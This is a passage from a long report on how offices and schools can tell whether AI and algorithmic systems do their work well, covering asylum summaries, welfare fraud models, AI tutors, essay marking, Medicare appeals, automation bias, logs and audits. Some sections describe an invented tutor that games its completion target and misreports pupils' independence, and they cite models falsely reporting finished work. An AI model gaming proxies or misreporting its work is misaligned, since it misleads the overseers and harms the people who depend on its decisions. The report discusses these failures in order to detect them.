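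The summary leaves out the warrant and the explanation of the dates, the two facts that help him most. A decision-maker who relied on it could reasonably conclude that he was not credible. Yet every sentence in it is true, and it is short, clear and in the right format. A program could confirm that it covers the required topics and that each statement matches something in the transcript.

The Home Office's specialists might not fail this summary either. Illingworth quotes the department's marking rules, under which a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly on factual consistency. Reviewers also score relevance, which covers whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone does not fail it. A careful reviewer could still decide that such a one-sided summary was not useful.

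The decision-maker could catch the omission by reading page 43 of the transcript, but the pilot version of the summary gave no page references to direct her there. The claimant would recognise the problem at once, but he does not see the summary. If he appeals, he might get to explain the calendar to a judge, and the judge might allow the appeal without anyone learning that the summary was at fault.

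As with the refused disability claim, an honest error, a bad instruction or misalignment could each have produced the same text. A researcher could investigate by moving the explanation of the dates to the beginning of the transcript and running the tool again. If the explanation then appeared in the summary, its position in the transcript had mattered, but the researcher would still need to know what the tool had been told to do.

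A reviewer could also list the important facts in a batch of transcripts, mark which ones favour the claimant, and count how many of each kind the summaries kept. If the summaries kept nine out of ten unfavourable facts but only six out of ten favourable ones, they would be biased even if every sentence in them was true. The published evaluations contain no such count.

### How Amsterdam stopped its own system

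Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a welfare system, thoroughly enough to learn that it did not work. The system used 15 pieces of information about each applicant to predict which benefit applications deserved an investigation. The city chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. Like the systems in the three scandals, it was not a language model.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tested its model. The city wanted to run fewer investigations, find a real problem in a larger share of them, avoid bias, and do better than its own caseworkers. It first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Human experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and recorded which flags were wrong.

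The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city adjusted the training data, and most of this gap disappeared. In mid-2023 the city tried the adjusted model on live applications, where it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem than those the caseworkers had chosen. The city shelved the model in late November 2023.

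According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, political pressure contributed to that decision. A council of welfare recipients that the city had consulted had also sharply criticised the project. But the city could judge the model because it had defined success beforehand, and because investigators checked the flagged applications and recorded the model's errors. If the city had counted only the investigations it opened, it would have seen an increase.

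The test had limits. During the live trial the model entirely replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The city admitted that deciding which cases deserved investigation involved subjective judgement, and it could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. The test also measured whether the city was investigating the right people, not whether applicants received the right benefits or how they fared without them.

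Smart Check was easier to test than a summary tool, because each flag led to an investigation that could prove it wrong. To test asylum summaries in the same way, specialists would have to read each transcript and decide what the summary should have contained. For each case sampled, that would take much of the time the tool saves. Other authorities have skipped even the easier kind of check. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

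## Schools: when practice scores rise and learning does not

A teacher has no method as direct as Amsterdam's investigations for checking whether a pupil has learned to solve equations. A pupil who can solve them on Friday may have forgotten how by spring. If she does well in the spring exam, private tutoring may be part of the reason.

In the meantime, schools rely on exercises, homework and essays. These used to be a rough guide to learning, because a pupil who had not understood the work usually handed in something poor. AI makes them a weaker guide, because a good essay may now reflect what the student knows, what the AI wrote, or some of each. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites UK surveys in which 92 per cent of undergraduates used generative AI and 88 per cent had used it in preparing assessed work.

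### A maths experiment in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) showed how far practice scores and learning can diverge. The study took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions covering some 15 per cent of the term's maths curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

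The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three groups, which differed only in the help they had during practice. One group had textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with longer instructions. It was instructed to give hints rather than full solutions, and its instructions included the correct answer and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

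The table gives average scores out of 100 for the main sample of 839 students. Each AI group's score is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect.

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and made no measurable difference to exam scores. A school that saw only the practice scores would have ranked the textbook group last, although that group did at least as well in the exam as the other two. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that the safeguards in GPT Tutor reduced the harm, but that the experiment did not show they improved learning.

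The likely reason is that students copied GPT Base's answers. When Bastani and colleagues tested it on the practice problems, it answered only 51 per cent correctly. If students had studied its faulty reasoning, they should have done worse on the matching exam problems, but the researchers found no evidence of this. Students also failed to catch simple arithmetic errors, and their most common request was for the answer.

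Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

GPT-4 is an old model. A current one would make far fewer mistakes on high-school maths, which would raise practice scores further without giving students any more reason to think for themselves. The study also covered only one school, and students took the exam minutes after practising, so it does not show what they remembered months later.

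### Trials of newer tools

Later experiments are more encouraging. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain in test scores of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. By comparison, the median effect in a large collection of education trials is 0.10 standard deviations.

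In their own experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers allowed some of them to use AI, and about 70 per cent of those did, nearly always ChatGPT. Everyone then took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), though chance could explain a gap of that size. Some students broke the rules on the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the initial gain.

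The results depended on how students used the AI. Those who had it do the work scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on their essays than the group without AI. A week later, writing unaided, they did slightly worse than that group. These students made up only 9 per cent of AI users, probably six or seven people, and they had chosen to work this way. But Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that assigned students to different ways of using AI, and in four of them, steering students away from ready-made answers raised their later test scores.

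Everyone in that experiment had the same amount of time, whereas students at home can stop as soon as they finish. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It compared problems that were easier to hand to a chatbot with those that were harder, and supervised work with unsupervised work, and concluded that AI had reduced both study time and learning. It was not a randomised trial, so other differences between the problems or students might explain part of the result. Rismanchian, one of the researchers, told the education think tank FutureEd that the same thing might be happening in writing and science.

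*Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI, 2026), the largest of the recent trials, covered 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Google's Gemini in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, and pupils worked with Gemini in pairs. Test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Pupils who were already strong in maths benefited most. The pair work and lesson structure may have contributed to the gain, as well as the AI. Google was testing its own product, but it published its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside company to write and run the tests, separately from the lessons with Gemini.

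*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 standard deviations from Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science, compared with students' usual revision. Of the 929 students who took the first test, 644 took the last one. The dropout rate was higher in the control group (33 per cent) than in the Medly group (28 per cent), so the trial may have overstated or understated the benefit, depending on whether the control group mainly lost stronger or weaker students.

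Google and the learning platform Eedi tested an AI model adapted by Google for teaching with 165 pupils in UK secondary schools. Human tutors supervised the model. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that it was at least as effective as human tutoring on every learning outcome measured. Human tutoring is a demanding comparison, but the study provides little evidence of how the model would do without supervision.

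Not every trial found a gain in exam scores. In a trial of 148 students, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025, *Generative AI alone may not be enough*) tested an AI tutor for writing mathematical proofs. Homework scores rose significantly, but exam scores did not. A trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit, but a lecturer who looked only at the homework would still have been too optimistic about the tutor.

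Taken together, the trials do not suggest that AI tutoring is generally harmful, but they show that high practice scores are a poor way to tell whether a tutor is teaching students or mainly finishing their exercises for them.

### When a program marks the essays

Schools can also use AI to grade the work. Developers usually test an automated grader by comparing its marks with those of human graders, often with a measure called quadratic weighted kappa:

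kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The calculation squares the distance between two marks, so a gap of two grades counts four times as much as a gap of one. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies and found values from 0.00 to 0.97. Only seven of the studies used essays that tested subject knowledge, and most of the others tested language skills.

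High agreement with teachers does not show that an automated grader rewards the right things. In the 1960s, a program called Project Essay Grade predicted teachers' marks from features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. This can work reasonably well because students who argue well often write longer, more polished essays. But suppose five essays in a hundred are fluent and wrong. A program that rewards fluency could misjudge all five and still agree closely with teachers overall. Fluency also becomes a weaker sign of a good argument once students use AI to make every essay fluent, as Goodhart's law would predict. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) notes that many automated graders agreed well with people but were easy to mislead.

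Corsi and colleagues tested how well three recent language models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, marked 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. The highest kappa between a model's marks and the human marks was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. Human markers often disagree too. In earlier research on comparable work, correlations between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best model at Cambridge had a correlation of 0.67 with the human marks, within that range. At the other two universities, the models' correlations were near the bottom of the range or below it.

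All three models gave too many middling marks. They marked work that people had placed below 50 about 12 points higher than people did, and first-class work lower by about as much. When human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks typically differed by 2.5 to 3. Unreliable human marks explain some of this, but the models' marks were also much less spread out. If the same pattern held over time, a department that relied on AI marking might see a 10-point decline in its students' work as one of about 3 points.

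A second AI marker would not have helped much, because all three models erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with the 19 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. At Manchester Metropolitan, the models agreed with one another most and with human markers least. Giving the models the university's full marking rubric improved none of them and made Gemini worse.

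Corsi and colleagues also measured 33 features of the writing, including vocabulary, sentence complexity and length. The human marks were reliably related to five of them, and the models' combined marks to 20. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because averaging several models' marks removes random variation and makes such relationships easier to detect. At Nottingham, the models' marks were not generally more closely related to these features than the human marks were.

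Other tests also suggest that machines don't always reward style more than people do. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that human scores on one set of essays had a correlation of 0.71 with length, while a language model relied less on length. Models did tend to mark more harshly than people. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found that automated graders of French language certificate essays did better than individual human raters on every measure of agreement. But on essays that divided the human raters, the programs still relied on linguistic features, while people seemed to draw on something else as well. Schools most need a second opinion on these disputed essays, but agreement figures are least useful there for choosing a grader.

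### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin

A measure that predicts an important outcome well may still do little to improve it. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used older predictive software, not a language model, to predict which middle-school pupils would finish high school on time. The software, called the Dropout Early Warning System, used more than 40 facts about each pupil. Schools received a list with a green, yellow or red label beside each name, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023).

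*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions with the graduation records of about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97 per cent of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, as did 83 per cent of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70 per cent of those labelled high risk. Given one pupil who graduated on time and one who did not, the system rated the second as the higher risk about 80 per cent of the time.

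The researchers tested whether the labels helped by comparing pupils just on either side of the cut-off for high risk. These pupils were nearly alike, but schools were advised to attend first to those labelled high risk. The label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2 to +12, so the system may have helped a good deal or not at all. The comparison also provides little evidence about pupils far from the cut-off.

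Accuracy was an especially poor measure of success here. If a school helps a pupil labelled red and she graduates, the prediction counts as a mistake. A warning system that prompted effective help would therefore look less accurate than one that schools ignored.

The state could not easily trace what happened after a warning. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state did not tell schools exactly how to act on the scores or systematically record what they did. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have directed help just as well by looking at schools and districts, since five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach would also be easier to act on.

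### A tutor that gives away too much

Suppose a company sells an AI maths tutor to a school. The company trains the model to maximise the number of exercises pupils complete, and instructs it not to state the final answer. A pupil asks for help with the equation 3(x − 4) = 18. A good tutor might ask her how she could get rid of the 3. This one tells her to divide both sides by 3, which leaves x − 4 = 6, and then to add 4 to 6. She types 10, and the program records a correct answer.

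The tutor has obeyed the rule against stating the answer, but the pupil has done only one addition. Hints like this lead to quick, correct answers, so training makes them more common. In this invented case, pupils finish twelve exercises in half an hour, up from six with an earlier version. A month later, the school gives pupils ten new equations to solve on paper. Those who used the new version solve four on average, while a comparable group who used the earlier version solve seven.

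| The school's dashboard | A test a month later, without AI |
|---|---|
| Pupils complete twice as many exercises | Pupils solve four equations out of ten instead of seven |
| Most answers after a hint are correct | Many pupils cannot choose the first step themselves |
| Pupils log in often and rate the tutor highly | Many have forgotten the method |
| The tutor almost never states a final answer | Pupils struggle when nobody supplies the steps |

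Better dashboards can help by describing the teaching as well as counting exercises. Google & Fab AI analysed pupils' conversations with Gemini in Sierra Leone and found that it asked guiding questions in 76 per cent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2 per cent. However, a count of direct solutions could miss a hint that leaves the pupil only to add 4 to 6. In Turkey, students with GPT Tutor spent more time with it and had more substantive conversations than students with GPT Base, but they did no better in the exam than students with textbooks.

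### Poor design or misalignment?

The harm in the Turkish study seems to have come from poor product design. GPT Base was instructed to guide students through each problem, but also to follow students' instructions carefully. Giving the answer to a student who asked for it complied with the second instruction. GPT Tutor ran on the same model, and better instructions and materials removed most of the harm.

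Whether the invented tutor is misaligned depends partly on what the company wanted. If the company cared about completed exercises only because they help sell subscriptions, the model did what the company wanted, though the goal was a bad one. If the company wanted pupils to learn and used completed exercises as a convenient proxy, the overgenerous hints are reward hacking, a form of misalignment.

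An investigator would also need to rule out a lack of skill. She could show the model pairs of hints and ask which would teach the pupil more. If it reliably chose the better hint but kept giving the worse one in lessons, lack of skill would be an unlikely explanation. She could then add a clear instruction to leave the reasoning to the pupil. If the hints improved, the original instructions were probably at fault. If the model instead kept giving the steps away in a form that the company's checks did not catch, for example by turning each step into a question with an obvious answer, that would be stronger evidence of misalignment.

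The tutor's reports to teachers could provide further evidence. If the model supplied every step in many logged lessons but reported that pupils solved the equations independently, it made its work look more successful than it was. The delayed test would reveal the poor learning in any of these cases but not its cause, and a school that buys a finished product may not have the instructions, training targets and logs needed to identify that cause.

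## What complaints, appeals, human review and logs still reveal

A school can test its pupils again a month later. Benefits offices and insurers rarely have an equivalent check for a refused claim, but they can look at appeals, complaints, the changes staff make to drafts, and computer logs of who opened which file. Most offices already collect some of this information, so using it costs little. Each source reveals some failures, but each can also look fine while an AI system does its work badly.

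### Why appeals cover so few decisions

An appeal is often the closest an office gets to ground truth, because a second person reviews the case and records whether the first decision stands. But appealed cases are not representative of all the cases an office decides.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) explains the general difficulty with the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him. Judges don't choose whom to release at random, and they may rely on something that no record contains, such as how a defendant behaved in court. A risk model that does well on released defendants may therefore do badly on the rest.

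Their remedy, which they call contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. For example, a court might assign cases at random, with one judge releasing 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releasing 80. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the ten the model rates as riskiest, and count how many of the remaining 80 failed to return. They can then compare that number with the number who failed to return among the strict judge's 80.

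An insurer with lenient and strict reviewers could use the same method to see how patients fare after treatments that the strict reviewers would have refused. But it would learn nothing about patients whom every reviewer refuses. If one AI system drafts all the decisions, there may be no lenient reviewer left to compare it with. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process that the system is supposed to improve.

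Appeals reveal only some wrong decisions. People appeal refusals, so wrong approvals are almost never reviewed, and most people who are refused don't appeal.

### What the Medicare figures can and cannot show

The health-policy organisation KFF has compiled figures for private Medicare plans. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the plans fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers overturned 80.7 per cent of those, again fully or partly. The refusals therefore divide as follows:

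| What happened to the refusal | Share of all refusals | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Someone appealed and the insurer overturned it | 9.3% | 380,000 |
| Someone appealed and the insurer upheld it | 2.2% | 90,000 |
| Nobody appealed | 88.5% | 3.6 million |

Count every reversal as an error and every upheld refusal as correct. If *r* is the share of wrong decisions among the refusals that nobody appealed, then:

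true error share = 9.3% + (88.5% × *r*)

If all of those refusals were right, insurers were wrong about 9 per cent of the time. The figure rises to 18 per cent if one in ten of those refusals was wrong, 54 per cent if half were, and about 98 per cent if all were. The appeal figures give no evidence about what share of those refusals was wrong.

About 81 per cent of the refusals that people appealed were wrong. The share could be much lower among the other refusals, because people probably appeal more often, and get more help from their doctors, when they have a strong case. But some people with strong cases don't appeal because they are too ill, don't know that they can, or pay the bill themselves.

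Appeal rates also vary a lot between insurers. CVS members appealed 19.9 per cent of refusals and Kaiser members 1.6 per cent. Kaiser overturned only 51 per cent of its appealed refusals, the lowest share of any insurer. This doesn't show that Kaiser made better decisions, because with so few appeals, the share of all its refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.8 to 99.2 per cent.

Even the lower limit of 9 per cent depends on counting every reversal as an error. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a required document. If a clinic forgets to include a patient's physiotherapy record, the insurer may be right to refuse the request and then approve it once the record arrives, though the patient will still have waited. If half of the reversals happened for this reason, the lower limit would fall to under 5 per cent.

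A refusal upheld on appeal can also be wrong. In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which administered his insurance plan, refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, according to a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Few patients have medical training to help them pursue a case that far.

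### Why the 2025 figures look different

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that private Medicare plans refused 12 per cent of standard (non-urgent) requests in 2025, compared with 7.7 per cent of all requests in 2024. They overturned 67 per cent of appealed refusals, down from 80.7 per cent. KFF compiled the two sets of figures differently, though some of the change may be real.

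The 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers, which together have 69 per cent of members. These insurers had to publish percentages but not the numbers behind them, and KFF weighted the percentages by membership. The weighting affects the average because insurers that require approval for fewer services tend to refuse a larger share of requests. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and refused 12.8 per cent, while Elevance received 3.0 and refused 4.2 per cent. If the two companies had equal membership, their average refusal rate would be 8.5 per cent weighted by members but 6.4 per cent weighted by requests.

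The 2025 appeal figures also leave out urgent requests. Current official guidance says insurers should combine their own reviews with any later outside reviews. The 2024 figures cover only appeals to the insurer. Since insurers didn't have to report how many refusals people appealed, nobody can work out a range of possible error shares for 2025.

The rules for appeals can also affect the overturn rate. When a private Medicare plan upholds a refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Private plans under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and plans on the federal insurance marketplace have no automatic outside review. The Medicaid plans overturned 47 per cent of appealed refusals, and the marketplace plans 43 per cent. Federal inspectors have suggested that the prospect of outside review leads Medicare plans to look at appeals more carefully. A high overturn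 rate may therefore partly reflect a good appeals process.

An overturn rate can also improve while decisions get worse. If an AI system starts wrongly refusing people who rarely appeal, the rate will hardly change. If its letters become more persuasive, people with good cases may give up, and the number of reversals will fall.

An office could learn more by recording the reason for each reversal, which insurers did not have to report, according to KFF. A reversal based on a new document reveals little about the first decision, but one based on a letter that was on page 41 from the start shows that the system missed it. A run of such reversals in long files would suggest that the system skips pages.

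### What people complain about

People can complain within days, and about things that no appeal covers, such as a broken website or an insulting letter. Complaints helped expose Robodebt, and clinics' complaints prompted Medicare officials to question one WISeR contractor's refusals. A cluster of complaints about the same thing is often the first sign of a problem.

Complaints are much less reliable evidence of the cause. Cigna's refusal of van Terheyden's blood test came from a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), which compares each bill with a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepts a given test or treatment. Six patients later sued over PxDx. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge accepted Cigna's evidence that three of them had received refusals that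 didn't involve PxDx. A fourth, Randall Rentsch, says he learned from ProPublica's article that Cigna had been using the system on patients' claims. Cigna says it had refused his claim about five years earlier, in February 2018.

People don't complain about mistakes they can't see, such as the missing warrant in an asylum summary. They also rarely complain about mistakes in their favour, such as an inflated grade or the approval of a claim the office should have refused. A system that errs towards pleasing people could therefore make decisions worse while reducing complaints.

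### When a person signs every decision

Many offices rely on staff to check a computer's suggestions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept these suggestions even when they are wrong, weakens this check.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

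In a related experiment by Gaube and colleagues, bad advice lowered accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person, so the source of the advice may matter less than its presence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. In a benefits office, accepting a refusal might take one click, while changing it might mean reading 60 pages and writing a new letter.

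*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a milder effect, with rates of following wrong AI advice of 9.0 per cent among the general public and 3.9 per cent among cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison with the mammograms, but automation bias clearly varies. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that studies disagree on whether time pressure makes it worse.

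Governments nevertheless rely heavily on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. The policies can then make matters worse, because promising human review makes a faulty system seem acceptable and lets its operators blame the reviewer.

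Green is also wary of treating overrides as proof that oversight works, since a reviewer may replace a good recommendation with a bad one. He cites evidence of judges doing harm when they overrode risk-scoring tools. But he also describes how child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of a screening tool's errors. Those staff could compare the score with the original reports of concern about each child, whereas a clerk who sees only a finished refusal letter has no such records to check it against.

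According to ProPublica, Cigna's records show that its doctors used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor described approving 50 refusals at a time in ten seconds. The company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases. It expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal.

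Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It says it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine claims, and that the reviews happen after patients have been treated. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to decide whether some services were medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and rejects the plaintiffs' description of the reviews.

The court has not decided who is right. The judge dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits but let them amend and refile (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). The judge allowed the claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to proceed (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). When the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August, they were still gathering evidence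 and planned to argue until March 2027 about whether the case could become a class action.

PxDx shows that a doctor's signature on each refusal is weak evidence that the doctor looked at the claim. The system works from a list that people wrote, so the example has no direct bearing on misaligned AI.

### Why few overrides can mean two opposite things

If staff change only 2 per cent of an AI system's drafts, a manager may conclude that the system is nearly always right. The same figure could come from staff who approve almost everything. In this invented example, two offices each send out 1,000 letters:

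| | Good system, careful clerks | Poor system, careless clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with the wrong decision | 20 | 200 |
| Share of wrong drafts that clerks catch | 90% | 9% |
| Overrides | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong letters sent | 2 | 182 |

Both offices would report an override rate of 1.8 per cent, although the second sends out 91 times as many wrong letters. If the rate falls, the system may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped checking the drafts. A high rate is ambiguous too, because clerks may be changing correct drafts.

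To tell the two offices apart, a manager needs to know how many drafts were wrong to begin with, which usually means checking a sample independently. It also helps to ask clerks for their own decision before they see the draft. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure of automation bias that counts the cases where a person first gives the right answer, then switches to the computer's wrong one.

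Reviewers' working conditions affect how informative an override rate is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers know they have the right to override, practise on cases known to be wrong, and see how confident the system is. It adds that overriding should not harm reviewers' careers where managers measure throughput. A scorecard that ranks reviewers by speed would penalise them for overriding.

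### Comparing similar cases

An office can compare decisions even when it doesn't know which are right. If two applicants with the same illness and income get different decisions, at least one is probably wrong. The office can also run the same file through an AI system twice, or rearrange the file as in the asylum example, and see whether the decision changes.

This test cannot catch a system that makes the same mistake every time. Robodebt's averaging was perfectly consistent, and so would be a system that never reads past page 20, as long as the useful evidence always came later. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' agreement to fill in missing outcomes, but only where there is reason to think the agreement comes from expertise. There is less reason to think so when two AI models agree, since the three models in the essay-marking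 study mostly erred in the same direction.

### When approval rates move

A sudden change in the share of claims that an office approves is easy to spot and deserves an explanation if it follows a software update, though the cause may be harmless. For example, some insurers exempt doctors with good records from review, a practice known as gold carding. If an insurer approves 96 per cent of requests from these doctors and 84 per cent from the rest, and each group submits the same number, its overall approval rate is 90 per cent. Once it exempts the doctors with good records, the rate among the requests it still reviews falls to 84 per cent, even though it decides those requests as it did before.

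Comparing insurers' refusal rates can be just as misleading. UnitedHealth's rate in 2024 was three times Elevance's, but UnitedHealth required approval less often, so both refused about 13 requests per 100 members.

Approval rates also do not reveal errors that cancel out. If a new model refuses 50 eligible people and approves 50 ineligible ones, the rate does not change. The rate also stays the same if the system has been equally wrong since its first day, because there is no earlier, better period to compare it with.

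### What logs record

Activity logs are the most direct evidence of whether the work was done. They can show which pages an AI system opened, which searches it ran, and how long a clerk had the file open before signing. Reporters learned from timing records of this kind that Cigna's reviews averaged 1.2 seconds. Unlike appeals, logs can cover every case, including approvals and uncontested refusals.

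Logs can show that a page was opened, but not whether it was taken into account. An AI system may load all 60 pages and ignore the specialist's letter, and the log will still show that it opened every page. If managers reward time spent on each file, clerks can leave files open while they do something else. The office also needs access to the logs, which the supplier may control, and must keep them long enough to be used in a late appeal.

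The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring AI systems' actions and outputs can reveal mistakes and unauthorised behaviour, but that many of the techniques are new and researchers do not understand their limits well. Some logs include the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but the Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this reasoning is becoming a less dependable signal.

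### Asking the model

The model's own account of its work is the easiest signal to collect and the easiest to misread. An office that collected statements like the one in the disability refusal letter would find every review described as thorough, even if some were not.

Asking models directly can reveal more, since they often disclose their shortcuts when asked. But Greenblatt found that models also sometimes falsely report that they have finished, and a model that misread a blurred scan cannot report an error it hasn't detected.

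The most useful questions have answers that someone can check. "Which pages did you open?" is better than "Was your review thorough?" because the office can compare the answer with the log. One mismatch could be a technical fault, but repeated mismatches would be strong evidence of apparent-success-seeking, even if the decisions turned out to be right.

### Ranking the signals

The ranking below is a judgement about how well each signal could expose, in an office that records no outcomes, an AI system that skips work and hides the fact. The order would change for other failures. For example, complaints would come first if the problem were long delays.

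| Rank | Signal | Failures it can catch | Failures it misses | When it looks healthy despite failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Activity logs | Unopened pages, skipped checks, hasty sign-off | Poor judgement about pages the system did open | The system opens every page but ignores some |
| 2 | Appeals, with reasons for reversals | Wrong refusals, especially where the evidence was already in the file | Wrong approvals and refusals that nobody appeals | People with good cases give up |
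| 3 | Consistency tests | Decisions that depend on chance or irrelevant details | Mistakes the system makes every time | All similar applicants get the same wrong answer |
| 4 | Complaints | Delays, rude or baffling letters, obvious mistakes | Hidden omissions and mistakes in people's favour | People don't know that anything is wrong |
| 5 | Approval rates | Large, sudden changes | Errors that cancel out or were there from the start | Wrong approvals balance wrong refusals |
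| 6 | Staff overrides | Mistakes that staff can see in the draft | Mistakes that only the full file would reveal | Staff approve nearly everything |
| 7 | The model's own account | Shortcuts the model admits when asked | False reports and mistakes the model hasn't noticed | The model reports that every review was complete |

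## Auditing a sample of cases

An office cannot use any of these signals to learn what share of its decisions are wrong. To find that out, someone has to work out the right answers to a set of cases independently of the system that decided them. Doing this for every case would mean doing all the work twice, so auditors use a sample.

### Having experts decide again

The most direct method is to have experts decide real cases a second time without knowing what the office decided. An auditor draws cases at random from all the approvals and refusals the office closed last month. She gives the experts the original files but removes the AI system's draft, the clerk's decision and the letter, because people who have seen a suggestion tend to go along with it. Each expert decides the claim and notes which evidence settled it. A second expert decides some of the same cases, so the auditor knows how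 often experts disagree.

An expert who worked through the 60-page disability file would find the specialist's letter on page 41 and approve the claim. This kind of review mostly requires the expert's time. If each file takes three hours, 300 files would take 900 hours, or about half a year's work for one person.

Experts who have only the file may repeat some of the office's mistakes. If the office never asked for a crucial document, they will probably reach the same wrong decision. They may also misread a rule the same way the office did. Because the method compares decisions, a system that skipped 40 pages of a claim would still pass if the claim deserved refusal anyway. The auditor also has to compare the letter with the log to catch this. For essays and support plans, a second opinion may show only that good experts disagree.

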